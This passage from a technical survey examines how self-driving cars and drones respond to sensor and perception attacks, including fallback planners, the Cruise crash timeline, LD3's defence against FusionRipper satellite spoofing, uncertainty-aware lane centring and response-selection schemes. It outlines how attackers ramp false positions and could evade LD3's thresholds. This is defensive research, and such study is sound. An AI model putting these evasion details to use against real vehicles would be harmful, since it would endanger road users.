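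The vehicle's fallback was to brake to a stop. The maximum permitted perception error was 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. A second network was trained to reproduce images from clear mornings, and the anomaly score measured how badly it reproduced each new image.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed faults stayed within the predicted limit at every risk tolerance they tried. False alarms were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. The aircraft would otherwise have failed in more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped it.

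The experiment connects a perception monitor to a response and measures the result. Few of the detectors discussed so far have been tested this way. However, the faults came from weather, and the calibration runs included the same kinds of weather as the tests. The aircraft also had nothing behind it, so stopping was always safe.

The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. This hardly matters if false alarms are very rare, but a car that had five an hour would soon be stranded.

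### Allowing time for a slower judgement

A later system, AESOP, can resume normal operation if an alarm turns out to be harmless. It combines a fast detector for unusual scenes with a large language model that either selects one of several fallbacks or lets the vehicle continue (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*).

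This judgement takes time, so the planner has to keep the options open until it arrives. If the language model needs at most *K* steps, the planner requires the fallback plans to share their actions for that long:

*u*^i_(t:t+K) = *u*^j_(t:t+K) for all fallback plans *i* and *j*

The plans diverge only after the answer is due. In practice, the vehicle usually slows down after an alarm because this keeps more options available. The planner guarantees that at least one fallback is always available, but there may not be several.

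The team compared three planners in 500 simulated drone flights, assuming the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to respond. In every flight with AESOP, the drone reached the fallback area the language model had chosen. It did so in 23% of flights with the earlier fallback method, which does not allow for this delay, and in 15% with a planner that looked for a fallback only after detecting the danger.

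The drone flew at about 2.5 metres per second, so it covered less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds. A car on a motorway would cover 45 metres in that time. In separate timing tests, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through a scene, and a smaller model 3.1 seconds. Braking from 30 metres per second, the car in the time budget would have stopped more than ten seconds before GPT-4 answered. Faster models would reduce this delay, but the planner would still need a reliable upper limit on it that holds even when the network connection is poor.

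The judgement can also be wrong. Given written descriptions of unusual scenes an air taxi might encounter, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Rejecting 90% of false alerts would be a large improvement for a car that gets them often, but missing 11% of the real dangers would be hard to accept.

The fast detector could create many of those false alerts itself. In the written tests, the team set the detector's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of normal observations as unusual. At that rate, a detector running 20 times a second would flag one normal observation every second on average. AESOP's driving test, in the CARLA simulator, covered only the monitor, not the planner.

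*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal operation, a model that understands images and text looks for possible stopping places, which for a car might be empty road shoulders. The system stores their coordinates and prepares fast checks for hazards near them, so after an alarm it only has to plan a path. The team tested this on drones and a legged robot. The vehicle test was limited to judging whether scenes described in writing were safe, and the best version reached a balanced accuracy of 90%.

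### Prepared fallbacks in driving planners

Some recent driving planners also keep a fallback ready, though for problems other than sensor attacks. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) deals with road users who may be hidden from view. Its planner carries out a new plan only if the car will still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do within certain limits. If it finds no such plan, the car follows the fallback stored in the previous step.

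This is close to the rule in fallback-safe MPC. If an alert identified the LiDAR as suspect, the planner could treat any area that only the LiDAR covers as hidden, and slow down accordingly. But the planner's guarantee assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that the planner considers everywhere other road users could go. In practice, it considers only where they could go while obeying traffic rules.

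*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) addresses what a car can do when its planner does not finish in time. The car can use the latest safe intermediate result, the path from the previous cycle or a path that brings it to a stop. A separate controller can calculate the stopping path in parallel, so that it is ready when the main planner fails. However, the planner and the controller would still make the same mistake if they used the same false list of objects.

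Some systems have less assurance for their last resort than for normal driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery path before the car follows it. If none passes, the car brakes conservatively, but this braking does not have to pass the same check. Braking may be the best choice available, but it is not necessarily safe.

### Railway signals and road lanes

Responding to an alert is much easier when doing nothing is safe, as in railway signalling. At a station, a signal box sends commands to signals and to points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. An attacker who could send false commands might move the points under a train or let a train into an occupied section of track.

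*Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (Heinrich, Gölz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that signals and points check dangerous commands with neighbouring equipment before carrying them out. For example, when a signal receives a command to let a train through, it queries the equipment along the route to check that the track is free. If the track is not free, the signal rejects the command and reports an alert.

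The signal then continues to show "stop", or the points stay where they are. A command can also get lost in the network, so the railway's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, already covers equipment that does not react. The checks do not apply to commands that set a signal to "stop", so a false alert cannot block those commands.

Railways also have more time. A modern electronic signal box takes about 6 to 18 seconds to set a route, so the time taken by the extra messages hardly matters. In tests on about a million commands from a training laboratory with model trains, the checks caught every simulated attack and raised no false alerts. They can be this accurate because a section of track is either free or occupied, whereas perception defences rely on noisy measurements. The rules do not yet cover some special cases, such as the extra track that must stay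 clear in case a train overshoots a signal.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second has no safe default comparable to leaving a railway signal unchanged. It may hit something if it ignores a suspect object and keeps driving, but if it stops, it becomes an obstacle itself. Railway signalling keeps other trains out of an occupied section, whereas on a road the drivers behind have to notice the stopped car and react in time.

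This difference also limits how far the aircraft experiment applies to cars. An aircraft stopped on an empty runway is in a recovery region, but a car stopped in a live motorway lane is in one only if the designers ignore the danger from following traffic when they define "safe".

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Moving out of the lane avoids that danger, but it requires the car to understand its surroundings. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco when it tried to pull over after a collision. Its sensors had not been attacked, but its software had misjudged the collision and so chose the wrong manoeuvre.

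According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software could respond to a collision by pulling over or remaining stationary, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, a human-driven car had struck the pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The software classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

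Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hit the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sent commands to steer and brake |
| 0 s | It hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly identified a side impact |
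| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 s | It began to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connected to the car, which was already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detected wheel slip and began to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stopped for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body resisted its movement and made a wheel spin, which triggered the final stop. The software still had not recognised that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

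The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would not have prevented the manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car stationary.

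A security alert could lead to the same kind of mistake. Suppose a defence reports a LiDAR attack and the car responds by pulling over. If the attacker has hidden a cyclist beside the car, it steers towards the cyclist. Pulling over and stopping in the lane can both lead to a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk.

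The Cruise car waited only 0.05 seconds between stopping and moving again. Uber's car in Tempe had waited one second before braking for a pedestrian. A moving car keeps travelling while it checks the situation, but a stationary car can often wait, although it may block traffic or be hit from behind. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Before it moves again, it should also know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. If an alert has cast doubt on the LiDAR, the car would have to confirm those positions with other sensors or with help from a person.

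## Correcting or discounting the suspect sensor

In the earlier motorway example, the car needs a trustworthy position estimate for the 7.5 seconds of braking. An alert can help the software produce one. It can replace the suspect sensor's readings with a prediction, give them less weight in fusion, or keep using them and report the uncertainty of the result to the planner.

### Replacing a sensor with a prediction

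If software knows how a vehicle normally moves, it can predict what each sensor should measure next. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, call such a prediction a software sensor. They built software sensors for drones and small ground robots, using a model with two equations:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx* + *Du*

Here *x* is the vehicle's state (its position, speed and angles), *x*′ is the next state, *u* is the state the vehicle is trying to reach, and *y* is the predicted output. The team estimated the four matrices *A* to *D* from records of normal operation. Further formulas turn the output into sensor readings, for example by converting a predicted altitude into the air pressure a barometer should measure.

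The software sensor works alongside the real one:

1. The software adds up the differences between the real and predicted readings over a short window, which was 0.575 seconds on one drone.
2. At the start of each window it resets the model to the real readings, which removes the error that has built up in the prediction.
3. If the total difference exceeds a threshold, the prediction replaces the real reading and the resets stop.
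4. The software continues to compare the two, and returns to the real sensor once they have agreed for long enough.

The last step signals when the sensor can be trusted again, which most perception defences do not do. It may fail after a long attack, because by then the prediction may have drifted too far to match even a genuine reading.

Choi and colleagues simulated attacks by adding code to the vehicles' firmware that altered the sensor readings. A false satellite position 20 metres to one side pulled a real drone off its route. With the software sensor, the drone deviated only slightly. Recovery usually lasted at least ten seconds. When the attack affected all the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, it lasted only about three seconds unless the software also used other sensors to correct the prediction.

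The team considers ten seconds long enough for an emergency landing or for a person to take over. A driverless car may have nobody on board to take over, but ten seconds would cover the 7.5 seconds of braking. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle, because the researchers allowed an error of up to 3 metres, nearly the width of a traffic lane, when they measured how long recovery lasted.

Software may also detect a slow attack late. In one test, the attacker shifted a small rover's satellite position by just less than the threshold, and the rover gradually drifted to the right. The software detected the attack only when the rover made a sharp turn that the attacker had not expected. The prediction then stopped the drift but could not undo the error that had already built up.

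### How prediction error grows

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, derive a limit on the error of a prediction that receives no new measurements. After *i* steps, the difference between the true state *x*′ᵢ and the predicted state *x*ᵢ satisfies

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* (1 + |*A*| + |*A*|² + … + |*A*|^(*i* − 1))

Here *ε* is the largest error the model can add in one step, and |*A*| measures how much it can amplify an existing error from one step to the next. The table uses invented numbers, with 50 steps per second and an *ε* of 1 millimetre.

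| Amplification per step | Maximum error after 1 s | After 3 s | After 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 15 cm | 38 cm |
| 1.01 | 6 cm | 34 cm | 4.1 m |

The total error levels off if old errors shrink, but if they grow by even 1% per step, the limit becomes useless before the car has stopped. Position on a road is hard to predict because other errors add to the error in position. For instance, a one-degree error in the car's heading becomes a sideways error of about 2 metres over the 112.5 metres of braking in the motorway example.

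Zhang and colleagues' method also deals with estimates that an attack corrupted before the alert:

1. During normal operation, the software stores its state estimates and commands. It trusts an estimate only once it is older than the longest expected detection delay.
2. After an alert, it takes the last trusted estimate from before the attack and uses the stored commands to calculate which states the system could now be in.
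3. It calculates how soon the system could become unsafe, which sets a deadline.
4. It looks for a sequence of commands that reaches a target state by the deadline without passing through an unsafe state.

This requires an alert that includes the attack's start time, which few detectors provide. The researchers assume the detector supplies it. They also do not guarantee that a suitable sequence of commands exists, since the system may already be too close to danger.

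The team simulated five systems under three kinds of attack, and the method recovered the system in all 15 cases. The calculation never took more than 55% of one control step. The case closest to driving was a vehicle that turns by running its left and right wheels at different speeds. An attacker falsified the measured speed difference, and the alert came 1.6 seconds later, which left 0.06 seconds to recover. The new method met this deadline, but an earlier method did not. However, the model and settings are not realistic for a car's position on a road, because an error in the speed difference shrinks by about 15% per step without any correction and the team set *ε* below one ten-millionth.

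In their paper on LD3, Shen and colleagues measured how well a standard motion model predicts a real car's position. On a recorded drive with many bends, the model's average error exceeded 1 metre within one second. They also tested SAVIOR, a detector designed for drones and rovers that relies on this kind of prediction. On recordings of real cars, it did only slightly better than random guessing.

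Prediction is more promising when it replaces only part of the input. Dash, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, first identify which sensors are under attack and report successful recovery in 93% of cases. For a car's position within its lane, the camera is often a better substitute than a prediction because it can measure the distance to the lane markings directly.

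### The attack that LD3 addresses

LD3 protects against FusionRipper, an attack on sensor fusion. The attacker follows the victim's car and transmits false satellite signals that place the car, for example, half a metre to one side of its true position. Usually this has little effect, because the LiDAR and motion sensors also contribute to the fused position. Occasionally those inputs are less accurate, and the fused position starts to follow the false signals.

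The attacker watches for the car to drift and then increases the false distance quickly, for instance by 20% every second. At that rate, half a metre becomes about 3 metres in ten seconds. The car steers in the opposite direction to correct an error that does not exist. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in more than 98% of Shen and colleagues' trials.

LD3's CUSUM test compares the lane camera's reading with the fused position, which the software converts into a distance from the lane centre using a detailed map. The test uses the fused position rather than the satellite position because the satellite position is noisy enough in normal driving that it would cause more false alerts.

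### Braking and steering after the alert

After an alert, LD3 changes both the planned path and the position estimate. The new path follows the centre of the current lane, and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Shen and colleagues rejected pulling over because the car would need to know accurately where the roadside is. They also bypassed the normal planner because it overreacted to the larger position errors during an attack and made the steering unstable.

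The car still needs to know where it is in the lane to follow the new path, but the alert does not show which of the two estimates is false. If the car used only the camera, an attacker could deceive it with markings painted or stuck on the road. LD3 therefore combines both estimates in a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives less weight to more uncertain measurements.

Normally each source reports its own uncertainty, but an attacker who controls a source may be able to influence that figure as well. LD3 calculates a new uncertainty from how far each source has recently placed the car from the lane centre:

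*R*_fused = *λ* √(Σ*D*_fused / Σ*D*_lane) + (1 − *λ*) *P*_fused

*R*_lane = *λ* √(Σ*D*_lane / Σ*D*_fused) + (1 − *λ*) *P*_lane

*D* is the distance from the lane centre in either direction, and each sum covers a fixed number of recent measurements. *P* is the uncertainty that the source reports. The setting *λ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the new measure counts relative to *P*. A source that keeps placing the car far from the lane centre gets a large *R* and therefore less influence.

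Suppose *λ* is 1, and the recent distances add up to 8 metres for the fused position and 2 metres for the lane camera. Then *R*_fused is √(8/2) = 2, and *R*_lane is √(2/8) = 0.5. If the filter used no earlier estimates, it would give the fused position 20% of the weight and the camera 80%.

Suppose the fused position places the car 1 metre left of the centre, while the camera correctly places it 0.2 metres to the right. The weighted estimate is 0.04 metres to the left, an error of 0.24 metres. The error would be 0.6 metres with equal weighting and 1.2 metres with the fused position alone. Reweighting reduces the attacker's influence on the steering but does not remove it. Stopping the car then limits how long the remaining error can affect the steering.

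Because the formula measures distance from the lane centre rather than error, it would favour a false position that placed the car exactly in the centre when the car was really near the lane line. This could happen in a slow attack, because the steering keeps moving the car towards the false centre. FusionRipper's error grows quickly, so the false source tends to show the larger deviation.

### Simple braking compared with the full response

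Shen and colleagues tested LD3 on 562 attack traces, which they made by applying FusionRipper to sensor recordings of real drives in a public dataset. Of these, 344 were on local roads and 218 on highways, and 170 had snow on the road. The attacker aimed to move the car 1.3 metres sideways on a local road or 1.9 metres on a highway. The car would touch a lane line at about 0.7 metres.

The researchers compared the full response with one that brakes as hard as possible but still steers by the fused position. The simpler response resembles the emergency stop in Baidu's Apollo software. Both versions used the same detector, which caught every attack and raised no false alerts, so any difference in their results came from the response.

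On one set of 182 highway traces, more than 75% of attacks reached their goal when the car only braked. With the full response, no attack did on any of the traces. In 4 of the 562 cases, the car temporarily crossed a lane line but returned to its lane before stopping.

The difference was greatest on highways because the car was moving faster and took longer to stop. At the time of detection, it was travelling at an average of 27.3 metres per second on highways and took about seven seconds to stop, so the attack could keep steering it off course long after detection. On local roads, it averaged only 3.8 metres per second and stopped in less than a second, which left a false position little time to steer it out of its lane.

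This is strong evidence that an alert and braking can be insufficient, although the test has two weaknesses. A recording cannot change when the car steers differently, so the researchers had to calculate the car's movement by assuming that an error of one metre to the left in the fused position moves the car one metre to the right. They also chose the detector's settings using the same traces on which they report its perfect score.

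A separate night-time drive of about 25 kilometres provides some support. The team added the deviations from a recorded attack to 98 stretches of this drive and also checked the same stretches without them. LD3 again made no errors, and the car stopped an average of 0.17 metres from the lane centre. With simple braking, one of the 98 attacks reached the attacker's goal for local roads. But a few hundred attack-free checks without a false alert cannot show that the false-alert rate is as low as a fleet would need.

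### LD3 in a simulator and on a vehicle

In a simulator, the software's steering determines where the car goes next, so the mirror-image assumption is no longer needed. Shen and colleagues added LD3 to Apollo and ran each combination of road and response ten times. The table shows the car's largest distance from the lane centre, averaged over the ten runs, and what happened to the car.

| Scenario | Car touches a lane line at | LD3 | Simple braking | No defence |
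|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, low speed | 0.83 m | 0.47 m, stopped in lane | 1.69 m, stopped across the line | 7.94 m, fell off the road |
| Straight road, high speed | 0.83 m | 0.69 m, stopped in lane | 1.64 m, stopped across the line | 7.93 m, fell off the road |
| City street, straight | 1.00 m | 0.67 m, stopped in lane | 1.02 m, hit the kerb | 1.84 m, hit a tree or barrier |
| City street, curved | 0.75 m | 0.43 m, stopped in lane | 0.90 m, hit the lane divider | 0.97 m, hit the lane divider |

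Simple braking kept the car on the straight road but made little difference on the curve. LD3 raised no false alerts in the runs without an attack, and the car always reached its destination. The simulator lacked the LiDAR map that Apollo's fusion needs, so the team gave the software the true position and added the error from a recorded attack. The experiments therefore tested the response to a false fused position, not the fusion itself.

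The researchers also ported LD3 to Autoware and installed it on a full-size test vehicle. They marked a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park and drove at 2 and 4 metres per second. As in the simulator, they injected a recorded attack trace directly into the localisation output rather than transmitting false satellite signals.

With LD3, the vehicle's largest distance from the lane centre averaged 0.27 metres at the lower speed and 0.36 metres at the higher speed, over three runs at each speed. It stopped within 0.1 metres of the centre. Without LD3, it drifted more than 2 metres, and the team had to press a remote emergency button to keep it from hitting a kerb.

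The trial confirms that the response can control a real vehicle's steering and brakes, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the camera would perform as the second source. Autoware's lane detector could only locate lines within the image, so the team calculated the vehicle's place in the lane from the map and the unaltered position. LD3 was in effect comparing the false position with the true one. The trial also did not include simple braking. At 4 metres per second the car needs only a second or two to stop, so the trial did not test the long highway stops where LD3's steering correction matters most.

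### Attacks on LD3 itself

An attacker who knows how LD3 works could try to stay below its threshold. The team used a CUSUM allowance *b* of 0.6 metres and a threshold of 0.1 metres. If the lane camera makes no error, the car can get just short of the lane line without an alert, at up to 0.7 metres off-centre for one measurement or 0.6 metres indefinitely.

Noise in lane detection can let the attacker push the car further from the lane centre. If the false position shifts exactly when the camera makes an unusually large error in the same direction, the car could be as much as 1.29 metres off-centre. This is less than the attack's highway goal of 1.9 metres, but enough to put the car across the lane line. Shen and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to know in advance where the camera will err and control the fused position almost instantly, neither of which is realistic.

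Attacking the lane camera alone is easier. The team used recorded effects of the dirty road patch, a pattern on the road that looks like ordinary dirt but distorts the lane lines the car detects. LD3 gave the distorted lines less weight, and the car's largest distance from the centre averaged only 0.08 metres. The attacker would still have made the car stop, and may want it to stop in a live lane.

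LD3 cannot protect the car if an attacker falsifies both the fused position and the lane camera's output so that they agree. Shen and colleagues argue that this is hard to do, because the attacker has to put the patch on the road beforehand but cannot predict where FusionRipper will begin to work. But an attacker who could choose when the position error begins, or project markings from a following vehicle, would not have the same difficulty.

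LD3 also leaves a gap where lane markings are missing, because it uses the map to switch itself off at intersections and similar places. In recorded tests, only 15 of 1,813 attack starting points led to a successful attack where markings were missing, because the attacker could not control when the fusion would fail. The share could be higher on a route with many intersections or worn markings, and the map does not show when fresh snow covers the markings.

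### Later work on false positions

Newer work on satellite spoofing focuses on detecting gradual attacks. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a detector that looks for many small steps in the same direction, using limits it recalculates from clean data. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the movement implied by satellite positions with the car's own motion measurements. On one set of real driving data, its neural network detected both attacks tested within four measurements of their start. An earlier alert would help LD3, whose response can only limit further drift once an attack has begun to move the car.

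*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) checks whether satellite data match the vehicle's visible behaviour, such as turning or standing still. One of its test attacks makes a stationary vehicle appear to move. Such an attack could make a car that has already stopped after an alert steer or brake as if it were rolling. A check on broad behaviour is probably less useful against a sideways error of half a metre.

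Some methods detect the attack and also recover a position. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) removes the manipulated signals and recalculates the position from the rest. Under satellite spoofing, the recovered position had a median error of 75 metres. The data came from a smartphone, which is typically accurate only to 10 to 50 metres even without an attack. A car needs its position to within a few tens of centimetres to stay in its lane.

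### Passing uncertainty on to the planner

LD3 needs a second source that measures the same quantity, but a simpler driver-assistance system may have only one camera to locate the lane. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a system can respond to doubt about its camera without replacing the camera. The researchers modified OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software, and tested it against the dirty road patch.

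Discounting a suspect input does not help if the attack has also corrupted the alternative. OpenPilot, for example, already weights its inputs by confidence. It plans a path from the left lane line, the right lane line and a path predicted by its neural network, and gives a lane line more weight when the network is more confident about it. The patch sharply lowers that confidence, so OpenPilot relies more on the predicted path. But the patch also bends the predicted path, and the car follows it out of the lane.

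Jiao and colleagues use the drop in confidence as the alert. They add a network that estimates the uncertainty of each point on a lane line:

*σ*²_total = *σ*²_model + *σ*²_data

The data term covers noise in the image, and the network learns to estimate it in training. The model term covers situations that the training data did not represent well. To calculate it, the software runs the network 20 times on the same image, switching off a random 20% of the connections in certain layers each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. The whole process runs about 20 times per second.

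The uncertainty then affects several parts of the driving software:

- The planner moves each lane line inwards by its uncertainty, which leaves a narrower area that is likely to be inside the lane. Points further ahead are less certain, so this area narrows with distance.
- It gives more weight to the line with less total uncertainty. If the left line has three times the uncertainty of the right, the right line gets 75% of the weight.
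- It can reuse the most confident result from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, to get past a brief disturbance.
- The steering controller keeps the car away from the shifted lane lines, and the car brakes towards a set minimum speed while confidence is low.

In simulation at 20 metres per second, the patch moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original system, enough to leave the lane, and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified system. The modification reduced the sideways movement by 55% to 91% across 12 combinations of patch position and strength. On recorded highway images, with a motion model to calculate the car's path, it reduced the movement by about 67%.

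Unlike a binary alert, the uncertainty indicates how cautious the planner should be and which side of the lane is more doubtful. Because the car can keep driving, a false alert is less disruptive than an unnecessary stop. However, braking is a fixed response to low confidence, and the paper gives no false positive rate for it. The normal driving results show that the car stayed centred, but not how often it would slow down over a long drive.

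The uncertainty is calculated from the image that the attacker has altered, so a patch designed to keep confidence high would not trigger the response. The tests did not include such a patch. LD3 can detect one if the camera and the fused position disagree, but a system that relies on one camera has nothing to compare that camera's output with.

### Correcting an object's label

An attack on an object's class needs a different correction, because the object's position may be accurate. When a screen on a truck makes a car classify the truck as a person, PercepGuard can report that the label does not match the movement. PhySense, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) developed, also proposes the correct label. It combines several kinds of evidence:

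1. It reconstructs each object's size, location, speed and acceleration in three dimensions.
2. It calculates how well the object's texture and dimensions fit each class.
3. A neural network identifies the object's behaviour, such as turning right, from its recent locations.
4. Fixed rules identify interactions between objects, such as one car following another.
5. A conditional random field, a statistical model of connected items, combines this evidence and looks for the set of labels that best fits the whole scene.

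The last step represents each object as a node in a graph and each interaction as an edge, so one object's label can affect another's. If an object labelled "pedestrian" is the size of a truck and keeps its distance behind a car in the same lane, its size and its interaction with the car both support the label "truck". An attacker who alters only the object's appearance leaves much of this evidence intact.

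Yu and colleagues report that PhySense detected wrong labels with over 99% accuracy and corrected them with an average accuracy of 98%, on two datasets of real driving and one from the CARLA simulator. Results were similar in 8.6 hours of driving tests with a Tesla Model 3, but slightly worse when other objects blocked the view. A vehicle's paths with and without PhySense differed by an average of less than 3 centimetres in each direction, which suggests that the extra processing does not disturb control. This comparison doesn't measure how much safer the corrected label makes the car during an attack.

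A corrected label fits the existing list of objects, so the planner can use it without a new message or a special rule. If a truck on a motorway is mislabelled as a pedestrian and the label is corrected to "truck", the planner can follow it at a normal distance instead of braking. But a false correction, unlike an ordinary alert, replaces a right label with a wrong one, and the planner cannot detect the error.

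At the attack rates assumed earlier, nearly all corrections in ordinary traffic would be false, even with a very accurate detector. The most dangerous would relabel a real pedestrian as a vehicle, because the planner might then predict that the pedestrian will keep moving along the lane. A safer design would pass the planner both labels with their probabilities. The planner could then keep the distance it would leave for a pedestrian until the evidence for a truck was strong, and brake hard only if the object's position and speed required it.

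## Choosing a response and involving people

A car may be able to respond to an alert in several ways, from slowing down slightly to stopping. The best response depends on how likely an attack is, what problems each response would cause if the alert is false, and how much harm it would prevent if the alert is real. A person can sometimes help, but only with enough time and a reliable view of the road.

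### The cost threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, given the alert and everything else the car knows. Suppose a response costs *C* when there is no attack and saves *B* when there is one, after subtracting the response's own cost. On average, responding gains

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is greater than zero when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a car has LiDAR, cameras and radar, and a defence reports that the LiDAR data may be false. The figures below for harm caused and harm prevented are invented. One unit is the harm caused by slowing down unnecessarily for ten seconds.

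| Response | Cost without an attack (*C*) | Saving with an attack (*B*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for ten seconds | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Give the LiDAR less weight | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Stop in the lane | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Discounting the LiDAR is riskier than slowing down because the other sensors are more likely to miss a real object without it. Stopping is the riskiest response because following traffic may hit the car. Slowing down is worthwhile if *p* is 1%, but *p* must be 20% to justify a stop.

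More than one response may pass its threshold, so the planner also has to compare their average gains:

| Response | *p* = 1% | *p* = 1 in 6 | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | +1 | +33 | +100 |
| Give the LiDAR less weight | −5 | +75 | +245 |
| Stop in the lane | −190 | −33 | +300 |

At *p* = 30%, stopping is better than doing nothing, but discounting the LiDAR is better still. Compared with discounting the LiDAR, stopping adds 190 to the cost and 300 to the saving, so it is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 190 / (190 + 300), or about 39%.

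The earlier base-rate calculation put the probability that a single alert was real at about two in a million. At that level, none of the three responses is worthwhile unless the benefit when an alert is real is about 500,000 times the harm when it is false. Slowing down could conceivably reach that ratio if it delays a passenger by one second and occasionally prevents a death, but a stop in a motorway lane could hardly do so.

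### When the attacker chooses the moment

Engineers can estimate how often fog or a broken sensor will affect a car, but an attacker can choose when to attack. Someone who knows that heavy rain causes many false alerts may wait for rain, when the car is most likely to dismiss a real one. The average attack rate over all driving then underestimates *p* in heavy rain. Past attacks are also a poor guide to a detector's true positive rate, since attackers can adapt to it, as they did in the PercepGuard tests.

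The attacker's aim also affects *B*. Suppose half of all attackers disturb the LiDAR only to make the car stop. Stopping for one of them costs 200 and prevents nothing, so the average saving from stopping falls from 800 to 300 and the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. If four in five attackers have this aim, the average saving is zero and stopping is never worthwhile. The threshold for slowing down rises only to about 2.5%, so the decision to slow down depends much less on guessing the attacker's aim correctly.

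Software can use game theory to choose a response without estimating probabilities. It finds the most damaging attack against each response, then chooses the response whose worst case does the least damage. Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, considered this method for a system that selects responses inside the vehicle, but rejected it because the models are too complex for a car's smaller computers.

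### REACT

REACT is meant to avoid waiting for analysts outside the vehicle. Hamad and colleagues cite a warning from the European Union's cybersecurity agency that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks.

An intrusion detector gives REACT the source of the attack, the affected component and the kind of result, such as false information or an unavailable system. The vehicle supplies its own state, which in the prototype is only its speed. REACT then calculates the attack's impact:

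*I* = *w*_S *S* + *w*_F *F* + *w*_O *O* + *w*_P *P* + *w*_E *E*

The letters stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy effects and for the driving environment. Each has a value of 0, 1, 10 or 100, and each *w* is a weight. The prototype sets *E* to 0 below 30 km/h and to 100 from 75 km/h upwards. The version that the team recommends then works as follows:

1. REACT lists the responses that suit this kind of attack, from a catalogue of 33.
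2. It selects the response with the highest benefit score among those whose cost score is below *I*. The cost score covers lost availability and performance.
3. It checks whether the response is possible. For example, switching to a backup sensor requires a backup sensor. If the response is impossible, REACT tries the next one, and "no action" is always available.
4. After a set time, the detector checks whether the attack has ended. If it has not, REACT cuts the response's benefit scores to about a tenth and selects again.
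5. If the response worked, REACT changes the weights at random by up to 20%, so that an attacker cannot easily predict the next response.

The responses in the catalogue come largely from computer security and include restarting or isolating a device, using redundant data, trusting a source less and notifying a security operations centre. The entry closest to a driving manoeuvre is "safe mode", but a carmaker would still have to define how the car drives in that mode.

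The researchers tested REACT in two scenarios on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with a processor similar to those in cars. The first was an attack on the front camera that affected acceleration at 70 km/h, and the second was a data leak from the entertainment system of a stationary car. REACT received a description of each attack, not altered images or network traffic. The slowest of the three methods for selecting a response took about 30 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels less than a metre.

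Selection is therefore fast enough for driving, but the tests provide little evidence about whether the selected response is right. In the camera scenario, the recommended method chose safe mode. When the team raised the speed from 0 to 50 and then 100 km/h, the impact score rose from 200 to 300, but the choice stayed the same. No vehicle carried out any of the responses.

REACT also assumes that the detector is reliable and that false positives need no handling. In the threshold rule, this means setting *p* to 1, which makes any response with a positive benefit worthwhile. If the detector raised five false alerts an hour, REACT could put a healthy car into safe mode five times an hour. Weighting the benefit of a response by *p* and the harm of a needless one by 1 − *p* would address this, but the detector would have to supply a probability.

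### Blending a cautious action with the normal one

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* presents RAIL, which varies the strength of its response with the estimated risk. It calculates a score from three cues, each between 0 and 1:

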